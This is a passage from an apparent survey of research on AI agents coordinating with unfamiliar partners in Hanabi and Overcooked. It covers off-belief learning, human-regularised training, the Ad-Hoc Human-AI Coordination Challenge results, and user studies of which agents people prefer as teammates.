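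The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other-play agents, which had no information about their partners during the game and therefore no fair way to beat chance. In a second test, two agents on a grid had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and could pick up an apple only if both were beside it. The agents with shared attention scored 0.446 with strangers, against 0.229 for ordinary self-play agents, and almost matched their self-play score of 0.460. All the partners in these experiments were programs that could share a map of their attention, and Benintendi and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

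## Avoiding conventions or learning the human ones in Hanabi

Other-play can only remove conventions that depend on labels, so it cannot remove a rule such as "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) went further in *Off-Belief Learning*. They trained agents to ignore whatever a partner might have meant by a move, because a private code works only if the partner reads more into a move than the move itself establishes. Other researchers have taken the opposite approach and used records of human games to teach agents the conventions that Hanabi players already have.

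### Treating the past as random

Suppose again that the table is empty and your partner tells you that only your newest card is red. What you should now believe about the card depends on how you think your partner chooses hints. By Bayes' rule:

P(card | hint) ∝ P(card) × P(partner gives this hint | card)

Taken literally, the hint leaves the card playable with probability 3/10. If your partner gives colour hints only for playable cards, the last factor is zero for the seven red cards that are not 1s, so you can be certain the card is playable. If your partner picks moves at random, the last factor is the same for all ten red cards and cancels out, so you know only that the card is red and the probability stays at 3/10. Play that relies only on facts the rules guarantee, such as the card's colour, is *grounded*.

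An agent that took its partner for a dice-roller in every respect would be useless, because it would never expect the partner to act sensibly on a hint. Off-belief learning therefore combines a random past with a competent future. It goes as follows:

1. Fix a starting policy π₀, for example one that picks every legal move with equal probability.
2. For each history *h* that a player might have observed, work out the belief B₀(τ | *h*). This is the probability that the game is really in situation τ, assuming that everyone has followed π₀ so far.
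3. Value each action *a* on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on: Q(*a* | *h*) = E[reward of *a* + value of continuing with π₁], where the average runs over the situations in B₀.
4. Let π₁ choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(*a* | *h*)/T). When the temperature T is small, the agent almost always takes the best action.

Hu and colleagues proved that this recipe has only one solution for a given π₀ and T. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on beliefs determined by π₀, so π₁ is determined there too. The values on each earlier turn depend on those beliefs and on the turns after it, so the same reasoning extends back to the opening. Ordinary self-play doesn't fix beliefs in advance, so it can have more than one solution. A player may use a red hint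 to mean "play" because the listener reads it that way, and the listener does so because the player uses it that way, but both could equally well settle on "discard".

They also proved that the new policy's expected score can't be much lower than the old one's when T is small: J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − *t*T/e, where *t* is the maximum number of turns.

Hu and colleagues approximated the beliefs because Hanabi is too large to compute them exactly. They had random agents play many games and trained a network on the records to guess a player's hidden hand from what that player had observed. The learning agent then plays ordinary practice games. On each of its turns, the program also deals an imaginary hand from the network's guesses, applies the agent's action to it, and simulates the partner's reply. The agent learns from this imaginary outcome. In the real game, a hint may correlate with a playable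 card because the partner intended it to, but the imaginary hand removes that correlation. Just giving the agent the grounded beliefs as an extra input would fail, because agents would ignore them and keep forming conventions.

Even a random partner in Hanabi conveys some information. A hint must touch at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured this effect in simulation and found that it lowered the failure rate of plays by at most about half a percentage point.

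The uniqueness proof also requires players to take turns. In the two-driver game, both drivers choose at the same time, so there are no earlier actions to reinterpret and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. The designers can rewrite such a game so that A chooses first and B chooses without seeing A's choice. B then assumes that A chose at random, finds left and right equally good, and picks one at random. A expects this and also picks at random. This solution is unique, but the drivers still collide half the time.

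### Alice, Bob and the removable wall

Hu and colleagues illustrated the method with Cat and Dog, a guessing game that Forkel and colleagues later used with different point values. In the original version, a wall hides an animal from Bob, and it is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Alice can turn the light on or leave it off without losing points, remove the wall and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop and gain 0.5.

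Partners who share a code such as "on means cat" earn 10, and partners with opposite codes lose 10. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, signalling with the light earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any Bob who acts on what he sees. If *p* is the probability that the two share a code, signalling earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 3/4.

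Off-belief learning finds the wall by starting with Bob. A random Alice turns the light on a quarter of the time, whichever animal she sees, so

P(cat | light on) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼) = ½

Guessing is therefore worth 0 to Bob and stopping is worth 0.5, so he stops whether the light is on or off. If the wall is gone, he sees the animal and earns 10. Alice expects this, so she values a signal at 0.5, ending the game at 1 and removing the wall at 5.

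In an older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, each level is the best response to the levels below, and the bottom level plays at random. The first-level Alice therefore expects Bob's *future* moves to be random as well. If Bob picks among his three options at random, he earns (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 on average, or about 0.17. Alice then expects to lose 4.83 by removing the wall, so she ends the game for 1.

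Hu and colleagues ran each method ten times and paired the resulting agents. Self-play agents earned 10 in about half the pairings and lost 10 in the rest, while first-level off-belief agents earned 5 in every pairing. A pair with a shared code would earn 10, so avoiding conventions lowers the reward whenever a reliable one exists.

### Adding inference back one level at a time

People playing Hanabi expect hints to mean more than they literally establish, and a partner who ignores this can hurt their play. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games from a 2017 experiment in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents, drawn at random for each game. Two of the agents chose hints by the action they wanted the person to take. The third, Outer, just gave informative hints. Judged only by what the hints literally established, the cards people played had a 38 to 41 per cent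 chance of failing with each agent. The plays actually failed 14.4 and 17.6 per cent of the time with the two agents that hinted at actions, and 34.4 per cent of the time with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but they pointed to playable cards less often, and people who took a hint as a cue to play lost lives. Two participants made more than half of the plays, though the difference also appeared within individuals who had played with both kinds of agent.

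Off-belief learning can restore such inferences. The designers use the finished grounded policy, level 1, as π₀ for another round of training. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from a level 1 player, who shares useful facts and avoids wasteful moves. A level 3 agent assumes they came from a level 2 player, and so on.

In the red card example, suppose a level 1 partner is three times as likely to give the hint when the card is playable as when it is not. The hint then raises the probability that the card is playable from 3/10 to (3 × 3)/(3 × 3 + 7 × 1) = 9/16, or 56 per cent. A level 2 partner accounts for this inference by listeners, so it hints more selectively. If it is ten times as likely to hint a playable card, a level 3 listener calculates a probability of 30/37, or 81 per cent, and may well risk the play. Every training run starts from the same random policy,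 so in principle every run goes through the same steps.

Hu and colleagues trained four levels, with five runs of each, and compared them with other-play agents built on the same network. They tested all of these agents with three unfamiliar partners. The rank-hinting partner was also an other-play agent, and it used rank hints to tell its partner to play. The colour-hinting partner had received extra reward for colour hints early in training. The third partner, a clone, was trained only to imitate human games from an online platform.

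| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hinter | With colour-hinter | With human clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows that a team can score nearly 21 out of 25 points in Hanabi on facts alone. The colour and rank were both known for more than 60 per cent of the cards it played. Only the rank was known for another 28 per cent, but these cards were safe to play whatever their colour, as any 1 is on an empty table.

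The later levels do use a convention, that a colour hint means "play this card", which emerges gradually from grounded play without anyone having chosen it. Fukushima and Puphal traced it by measuring how much less often plays fail than the literal content of the hints predicts. The difference is 1.6 percentage points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5, which the developers released but did not report on. Three-quarters of the level 5 difference comes from players playing a card immediately after a colour hint has touched it. Based on literal information alone, 41.1 per cent of these plays should fail, but only 0.8 per cent do.

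This probably explains why scores with the colour-hinting partner rise at every level while scores with the rank-hinting partner fall after level 2. Rank hints could also have served as the signal to play, as they do for other-play agents. Off-belief agents agree on colour because they all reason from the same starting point, and a partner who started elsewhere has no reason to use colour too. Wolski and colleagues found other-play robust to differences in programming but leave open whether off-belief learning is too. Small errors can also accumulate over levels. In Cat and Dog, a level 1 Alice hardly ever touches the light, so a level 2 Bob who sees the light on has almost nothing to base a belief on, and higher-level agents from different runs began to disagree.

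To measure how much the colour convention contributes to the score, Fukushima and Puphal prevented level 5 agents from playing a card right after a colour hint. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. Many of the blocked plays happened one turn later, because the partner's hint still implied that the card was good. When they prohibited all plays of cards that hints had identified only by colour, the agents lost 5.77 points. The agents had no chance to retrain, so these losses are upper limits on the convention's contribution.

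### What people do that no level learns

People and off-belief agents read hints alike in the most common situations. Fukushima and Puphal compared the agents with people on the website hanab.live. Plays straight after a colour hint were 40.9 points above the literal prediction for people and 40.3 points above it for level 5. For the conventions both groups use, people were not measurably closer to level 5 than to level 2, so going beyond level 2 makes the agents little more human-like.

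The groups differ in how they use hints on one card to convey something about another. The website's players learn the finesse, which requires a teammate to play a card that no hint has touched. In 193 cases, a human played an untouched card just after a colour hint on a different one. Taking the hints literally, the risk of failure averaged 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of the plays failed. Level 5 agents rarely attempt such a play and gain little when they do. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to express the finesse. Agents at each level interpret a hint using the policy of the level below, and at the lowest level a hint on one card conveys nothing about the card next to it.

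People also discard by convention. Players on the website always throw away the rightmost card that no hint has touched, which they call the chop. Their partners therefore know which card will go next and need to use a hint only when that card is valuable. Hu and colleagues listed predictable discarding and people's ability to adjust to each other during a game among the things their method does not capture.

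### Learning from records of human play

An agent that cannot work out the finesse by reasoning might still learn it from examples, most simply through imitation, or behavioural cloning. A network receives everything a human player had seen up to some point in a game and learns to predict that player's next move. Imitators do well in positions that people often reach. After an unusual move, the network has seen few similar examples, so it is more likely to make a mistake, which leads to an even less familiar position. These errors are serious in Hanabi because three misplayed cards end the game.

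A *best response* to imitation is an agent that learns by trial and error to score as many points as possible with the clone, whose behaviour stays fixed. This agent can recover from mistakes because it was trained to score points, not just to imitate people. But it also adapts to the clone's habits, including any that no person shares.

The third method keeps one agent and gives it two aims, to score well and to stay close to human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, start from a clone π_H and continue training by self-play, adjusting the agent π to minimise

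(1 − λ) × L(π) + λ × D(π_H ‖ π)

L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent's scores improve. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π_H(*a*) × ln[π_H(*a*)/π(*a*)], and the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If people in a given position play a card 80 per cent of the time and discard 20 per cent of the time, an agent that does the same has a divergence of zero. An agent that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.19, and one that reverses the human proportions has 0.83. The penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of choosing a move that people make approaches zero. The agent can therefore improve on human play where people vary, but it incurs a large penalty for dropping their conventions.

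Dizdarević and colleagues tested the penalty's effect by training several two-player agents from the same clone and changing only λ. They then had each agent play 5,000 games with itself and predict human moves in games it had not seen.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Games scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
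| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone itself predicted 67.4 per cent. Without a penalty, the agent soon abandoned the human conventions it had started with. It learned to play respectably with itself but coordinated badly with the clone. Starting from human play is evidently not enough to keep an agent close to it. A very strong penalty preserves the clone's weaknesses along with its conventions.

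The idea came to Hanabi from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for control of Europe and write their orders secretly at the same time. Dizdarević and colleagues credit two 2022 papers, by Jacob and colleagues and by Bakhtin and colleagues, which tied search and reinforcement learning to a model of human play. Bakhtin and colleagues worked on the version without messages, where players can only infer one another's intentions from their moves. A power in Diplomacy rarely does well without support from others, and a program that has only played itself may expect kinds of support that people would not think to give. Diplomacy players are also rivals, so a good model of human play helps to predict attacks as well as cooperation, whereas in Hanabi it is only useful for cooperation.

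*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied this approach to Hanabi with piKL3, which biases the agent towards human play in its search, imitation and reinforcement learning stages. In two large experiments with human players, piKL3 did better than an ordinary best response to a plain imitation model. Its main drawback is that it needs a great many human games to train the initial model.

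### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Until 2025, researchers tested such agents on private data with private stand-ins for people, so they could not compare results. Dizdarević and colleagues set up a common test. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live to train four human proxies, two for each number of players. Each proxy began as a clone of human play and then trained through self-play with the penalty described above (λ between 0.1 and 0.3).

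The second stage made the proxies much more reliable. The two-player clones had scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of their self-play games, but the finished proxies did so in 0.1 per cent or less. They still chose the same move as the human player 63 per cent of the time, and the human's move was among their four most likely 95 per cent of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people do and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game that the researchers checked move by move, 88 per cent of the proxies' moves followed the website's conventions.

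Entrants may train on 3,079 released games, 1,858 of them for two players. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, where each registered entry plays 1,000 games with them for each number of players. This prevents entrants from tuning an agent to the proxies by repeated trials. In an optional second test, the agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

The initial leaderboard, from 2025, gives these average scores. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a varied population of self-play partners, is one of the methods that use no human data.

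| Agent | Human games used | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 | not tested |
| Best response to imitation | released games | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with human penalty | released games | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
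| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | none | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| Imitation | released games | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to imitation* | *all games* | *22.59* | *23* | *18.80* |
| *Human proxies together* | *all games* | *22.76* | *23* | *20.86* |

The organisers added the two rows in italics for reference, since no entrant has access to all the games.

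With few human games to learn from, avoiding arbitrary conventions worked better than learning the human ones. Off-belief learning, which used no human games, beat the best response to imitation by 1.63 points. With all the games, the best response led by 1.55 points. The test favoured the best response, however, because its training partner was cloned from the same games the organisers used to build the proxies it was tested with. Its score is therefore better taken as an upper bound for this test than as a prediction of how well it would play with people.

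Other-play's median score of 19 is far above its mean of 13.91, which suggests that many games went well but a substantial number went very badly. Off-belief learning's median and mean are nearly equal.

The prediction test gave a very different ranking. It scores agents by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability the agent gave to the human's actual move), so lower is better. Imitation scored best, at 0.86, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 42 per cent, but was the worst partner. Self-play with the human penalty came next at 0.96 and was a mediocre partner. Off-belief learning scored 1.33. The best response to imitation scored 10.82, so it often gave the human's move almost no probability, but it was the second-best partner. An agent can work well with human-like players without playing as they would, as long as each side interprets the other's hints correctly. An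 agent that usually predicts the human move can still lose the game when it is wrong.

The penalty method depends heavily on the quality of the clone that anchors it. It produced strong proxies from 101,096 games, but from the released games it produced an agent that scored only 12.76 points, because it held the agent close to a clone that could barely play.

### Telling a model the rules

Players on Hanab.live have written down their conventions, called the H-Group conventions, so an agent can also read them. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that reasons in text before it answers. They described each position in words and asked for a move, with or without a summary of the basic H-Group rules, including the chop and the finesse. With two players, the rules raised the mean score from 5.43 to 9.91, but the median stayed at zero because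 the team still lost all three lives in at least half of its games. With three players, the rules made hardly any difference.

These figures are rough because the model played 100 games per condition, not 1,000, and the prompt printed in the paper swaps two numbers, giving the team three hint tokens and eight lives. Models have improved a great deal since. In *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, the strongest reasoning models averaged more than 15 points across all team sizes, although experienced people and purpose-built agents consistently scored above 20. That test did not use the challenge's proxies, so the scores are not comparable. The two-player result suggests that an announced rule can help an agent that has had no practice in the game, but that applying the rule correctly for sixty turns is much harder than knowing it.

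### One community's conventions

All the proxies learned from players who follow the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that these conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix according to skill, so the games vary in style. But the players have all studied the same guide, which lets them coordinate as strangers. In Fukushima and Puphal's sample from the same website, pairs with almost no recorded history together beat the literal prediction by 22.1 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for the whole sample. Level 1 off-belief agents from different runs beat it by 1.2 points. These agents can also cooperate at a first meeting, but they don't need shared conventions to do so.

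The leaderboard therefore measures how well an agent fits in with this community, and the choice of community may have been lucky for off-belief learning. The method independently produces the convention that a colour hint means "play", which the H-Group players also use. With a community that signalled plays by rank, the level 4 agent might have done no better than the 14.46 it scored with the rank-hinting agent. It scored only 16.76 with the human clone of 2021, which learned from a different website, though that clone had no second stage of training and was probably a weaker player.

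The games are also better than average. None of the released two-player games scored below 13 points, and their average is 23.37, while the unselected games that Fukushima and Puphal took from the same website average 18.52. Proxies that learned mainly from successful teams may be steadier than the people they represent. They may also be simpler, since Fukushima and Puphal found that clones trained on human games keep the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lose the ones specific to people. If the challenge's proxies have the same defect, they rarely make moves that rely on a partner understanding a finesse, so an agent that doesn't understand finesses loses less with them than it would with the real players.

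Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested the proxies against people, and name this as the next step. Scores with a proxy also don't show whether anyone would enjoy the partnership. Human skill in one community may not even carry over to other humans. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* found that expert players scored surprisingly low when playing for the first time with partners from a varied population.

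## Which Hanabi partners people prefer

Nearly all the results so far are scores. People who can choose their partners may also care whether they can follow what a partner is doing and whether it acts on what they tell it, and a team can score well without either. Three experiments recorded both the scores and what people said about their Hanabi partners.

### Equal scores and a clear favourite

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the hand-written SmartBot with an other-play agent of the type that Hu and colleagues had tried at the board-game club. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to like it more, because SmartBot's designer had not built it to play with strangers.

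The 29 participants each played a practice game and then three games with each agent. The order varied, and nobody told them which agent was which. After every game they rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

In the final comparison, people clearly preferred SmartBot to the other-play agent, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly. They trusted SmartBot more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and judged it more reliable and the better player. Only the question about mental workload produced no clear winner, and some people found the other-play agent undemanding only after they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One person complained of that agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

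Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored much lower with it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Over three games, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with that agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

Experience strongly affected how people rated the other-play agent. The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced gave it lower marks than the 10 novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts depend on recognising familiar situations, and that an agent with unfamiliar habits prevents this. Experts also have more conventions for a partner to break. A novice who hasn't learned that a colour hint means "play this" has no reason to be annoyed when the agent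 uses it to mean something else.

The study measured predictability indirectly, by asking players whether the agent was reliable. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news article about the experiment, reports that players found the learned agent "unpredictable, unreliable, and untrustworthy". But an unreliable partner can still be predictable. If it throws away every card you hint at, you soon learn to expect that.

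The experiment also did not show that the agents were equally good. With 29 people and unmatched decks, a real difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. One person's three-game totals with the two agents differed by 57 points out of a possible 75.

### Eight agents and 241 players

Siu and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment, described in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025). It used three off-belief agents (levels 1, 2 and 4), an other-play agent, and an agent trained by any-play, another method meant to prepare agents for strangers. It also used two rule-based agents, SmartBot and HolmesBot, and RandomBot, which played at random.

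Each of the 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another, both chosen at random. The first game with each was practice. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a competent partner.

After each set of games, participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. Siu and colleagues combined six of the answers into a teamwork rating of up to 35 points. The six statements covered good teamwork, understanding the bot's intentions, being understood by it, trusting it to do the right thing, expecting to do well together in future, and "The bot is predictable". The final questionnaire also asked which of the two bots was more predictable. However, the paper and its appendix report only the combined ratings, which don't show whether people found the best-liked agents more predictable.

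The off-belief agents were among the best rated, which showed that people could prefer a learned agent to a hand-written one. The other-play agent was rated about as highly as SmartBot, whereas the gap between them had been wide in 2021. The earlier sample was skewed towards experienced players, who had disliked other-play most, which may partly explain the change.

Before the human games, the researchers had measured how the agents played with one another:

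| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other kinds of agent | Variety of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 | 2.76 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 | 2.82 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 | 2.80 |
| Other-play | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 | 2.74 |
| Any-play | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 | 2.65 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 | 2.73 |
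| HolmesBot | 20.68 | – | 6.20 | 2.56 |
| RandomBot | 1.18 | – | 1.64 | 2.91 |

Other-play and any-play did best with unfamiliar kinds of agent, yet people gave both of them low ratings. Researchers had often assumed that agents with high cross-play scores would also please people. Across all the agents, the teamwork rating correlated with the various measures as follows:

| Measure | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
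|---|---|---|
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play, same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play, other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's move is tied to the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
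| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

RandomBot distorts many of these figures because it is extreme in almost every respect. For example, it loses its games so early that it seldom has the chance to play unplayable cards, and people disliked it for other reasons. Including it therefore makes people appear to like partners who play such cards.

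Without RandomBot, every correlation is weak. People's scores with an agent account for about 4 per cent of the variation in their ratings (0.20² = 0.04), and the variety of the agent's moves accounts for about 9 per cent. The strongest predictor is how closely successive moves are linked, which accounts for 11 per cent. Siu and colleagues fitted a curve to that measure, so the correlation does not mean that closer links are always better.

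An agent's scores with other agents predicted people's ratings of it better than its scores with those same people did, which surprised the researchers. Without RandomBot, however, the difference is small (0.23 against 0.20), and the 0.23 covers only the five learned agents. The finding that a team's score is a poor indicator of how its human member felt is better supported, since it also fits the 2021 results.

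### Moves that look like mistakes

People reacted strongly to some errors. Siu and colleagues estimated that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded cards it knew were playable would lower its teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. The same increase in how often it played such cards would raise the rating by only about 0.6 points.

However, the 9-point figure is an extrapolation beyond the evidence. Apart from RandomBot, the agents made this mistake at rates between about 0 and 0.5 per cent when they played one another. Over that range, the estimated difference is about 4.5 points. The rule-based agents made the mistake most often, so some other feature of those agents could explain the difference.

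The participants' complaints provide more direct evidence. Participants could press a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" at any time, and the researchers deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves. The agent had discarded a card it knew to be playable in 13 per cent of the presses that followed a discard, and had played a card it knew to be unplayable in 43 per cent of those that followed a play. Both errors had been rare in games between agents, at roughly 1 per cent or less.

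A player can recognise these errors without sharing any convention with the agent. Players see the agent's cards and know which hints it has received, so they can tell when it discards a card it knew to be useful. Almost any partner will expect an agent to avoid such moves, because that expectation comes from the rules of the game.

A move that looks like an error, such as a sacrifice, may pay off several turns later, after the partner has already lost confidence in the agent. Siu and colleagues recommend either training agents not to make such moves or explaining the moves to people beforehand. Avoiding these moves may lower the score. Explaining them beforehand is a small example of announcing a rule in advance, but none of these experiments tested it.

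### Varied moves can still be predictable

It may seem odd that people preferred agents with more varied moves if they also value predictability. The measure of variety is the entropy of the agent's overall mix of moves:

H = −Σ p(*a*) ln p(*a*)

Here p(*a*) is the share of turns on which the agent makes move *a*. The measure leaves out the situation in which the agent makes each move, but a partner can use that situation to predict the move.

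A partner that plays a card on a third of its turns, gives a hint on a third and discards on a third has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10, counting only these three kinds of move. It might follow a simple rule in which it plays a card if a hint has just touched it, otherwise gives a hint if the team has a token, and otherwise discards. Anyone who knows this rule can always predict which kind of move comes next. A partner that chose among the three at random with equal probability would have the same mix of moves, but nobody could do better than guess its next one.

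| Partner | Entropy of the overall mix | Uncertainty once you know the situation and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 1.10 | 0 |
| Rolls a die | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Always discards | 0 | 0 |

A partner that always discards is perfectly predictable but no help. A good Hanabi player has to play, hint and discard at different times, so some variety is a sign of responding to the game. RandomBot's moves varied the most, but it got the worst ratings because its moves didn't depend on the situation.

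As with HatBot's coded hints, though, the rule helps only a partner who knows it or can guess it. Siu and colleagues suggest that people like variety in Hanabi because they want a partner who explores different actions, and that they might well prefer a repetitive partner in a task such as manufacturing. Their data cannot show whether people like the exploration itself or simply like competent play, which involves varied moves.

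### Why seven agents cannot show what causes preference

Without RandomBot, the analysis covers hundreds of ratings but only seven agents. Each agent has a single average for the variety of its moves, so the evidence about variety comes from only seven values. Treating every rating as separate evidence makes the correlations look more reliable than they are.

The three off-belief agents had the most varied moves of the seven and were among the best liked. They share a training method, start from literal readings of hints, and differ from the other agents in many ways that nobody measured. The correlation between varied moves and popularity could therefore exist because people like something else about these agents. Adding an eighth agent that played varied moves but irritated people might eliminate the correlation.

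If the separate answers were available, a correlation between predictability and the teamwork rating would have the same problem. People who enjoy a game may give their partner high marks for everything, including predictability. The predictability answer is also one of the six that make up the teamwork rating, so the two would correlate somewhat even if predictability had no effect on the other five.

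A better test would change only one habit of one agent. For instance, researchers could build two versions that score equally well with people, only one of which always discards the card human players expect, and randomly assign people to them. A difference in preference would be good evidence that the habit mattered.

### Ratings with a human partner for comparison

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked about predictability separately in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. They mainly wanted to develop questionnaires about cooperation, and they used Hanabi to check whether the answers differed between good and poor partners. Each of 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a reinforcement-learning agent called Rainbow.

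Attig and colleagues predicted that people would rate the human partner as most cooperative, then Piers, then Rainbow. The designers of Piers had derived its rules from human play, while Rainbow had learned by playing with Piers. The results confirmed the predicted order, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Rating | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativity overall | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
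| Predictable in different situations | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Able to detect difficulties | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| The player's own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The gap between Piers and Rainbow was large, at about 1.2 standard deviations. The gap between Piers and the human partner was small and may partly reflect attitudes to machines, because players learned whether their partner was human just before they filled in the questionnaire. Those attitudes cannot explain the gap between Piers and Rainbow, since players knew by then that both were programs.

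Players found Piers as predictable as a human partner but rated the human as more cooperative, so predictability seems to be only part of what people mean by a cooperative partner. The human's biggest advantage in these ratings was in detecting difficulties. Players rated their own contribution about equally in all three pairings, so they did not blame themselves for the poor cooperation with Rainbow.

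The experiment does not show that people dislike learned agents in general. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, found that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners play well only with partners they trained with. Rainbow was therefore already likely to do badly with people, whereas off-belief agents, also trained by reinforcement learning, were among the favourites in 2025. Attig and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with game scores, so Rainbow may have seemed uncooperative largely because its teams did badly. They warn that people who answer many questions in one sitting tend to give similar answers to all of them.

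None of the three experiments included an agent trained on records of human games, so there is no direct evidence on whether people prefer an agent that has learned their conventions this way. Such an agent can score well. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) built a model from 376 of his own Hanabi decisions and trained an agent to play with it. In a contest with 21 unfamiliar players, the agent averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief agent, but the contest measured only points, not the players' preferences.

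### When people understand every agent equally well

An experiment outside Hanabi shows that preferences can differ sharply even when people find every agent equally easy to understand. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people work with rule-based agents to catch moving targets on a screen. Each target was worth points towards a shared team score and disappeared once either player caught it. The five agents differed in how much they accounted for the person's actions. One, called Ignorant, ignored which targets the person was chasing.

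People gave all five agents similar ratings for the statement "I understood the bot's intentions". But when targets were scarce, they chose the agent Ignorant in only 20 per cent of its pairings with other agents, even though its teams had the highest average score. Teams with another agent, Omit, scored almost as high, and people chose Omit 65 per cent of the time.

People tended to choose agents whose scores were close to their own. When targets were scarce, they also tended to reject agents that often took a target the person was already chasing. Neither the person's score nor the agent's helped predict the choice by itself.

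## Overcooked with partners the agent has never met

In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, both players can see the whole kitchen and nobody needs to give hints. Agents trained by self-play still do badly with strangers, often because they block corridors or wait for help that never comes. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use the game to study coordination with new partners.

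### Two kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted the commercial video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it onto a plate and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move one square, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of it, for example by picking up an onion.

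Two of the five original kitchens appear in almost every later study:

- *Coordination Ring* has a corridor one square wide around a central counter, with onions at the bottom left and pots at the top right. The cooks can't pass each other. If both walk clockwise, or both anticlockwise, they stay out of each other's way, but if they walk in opposite directions they block each other.
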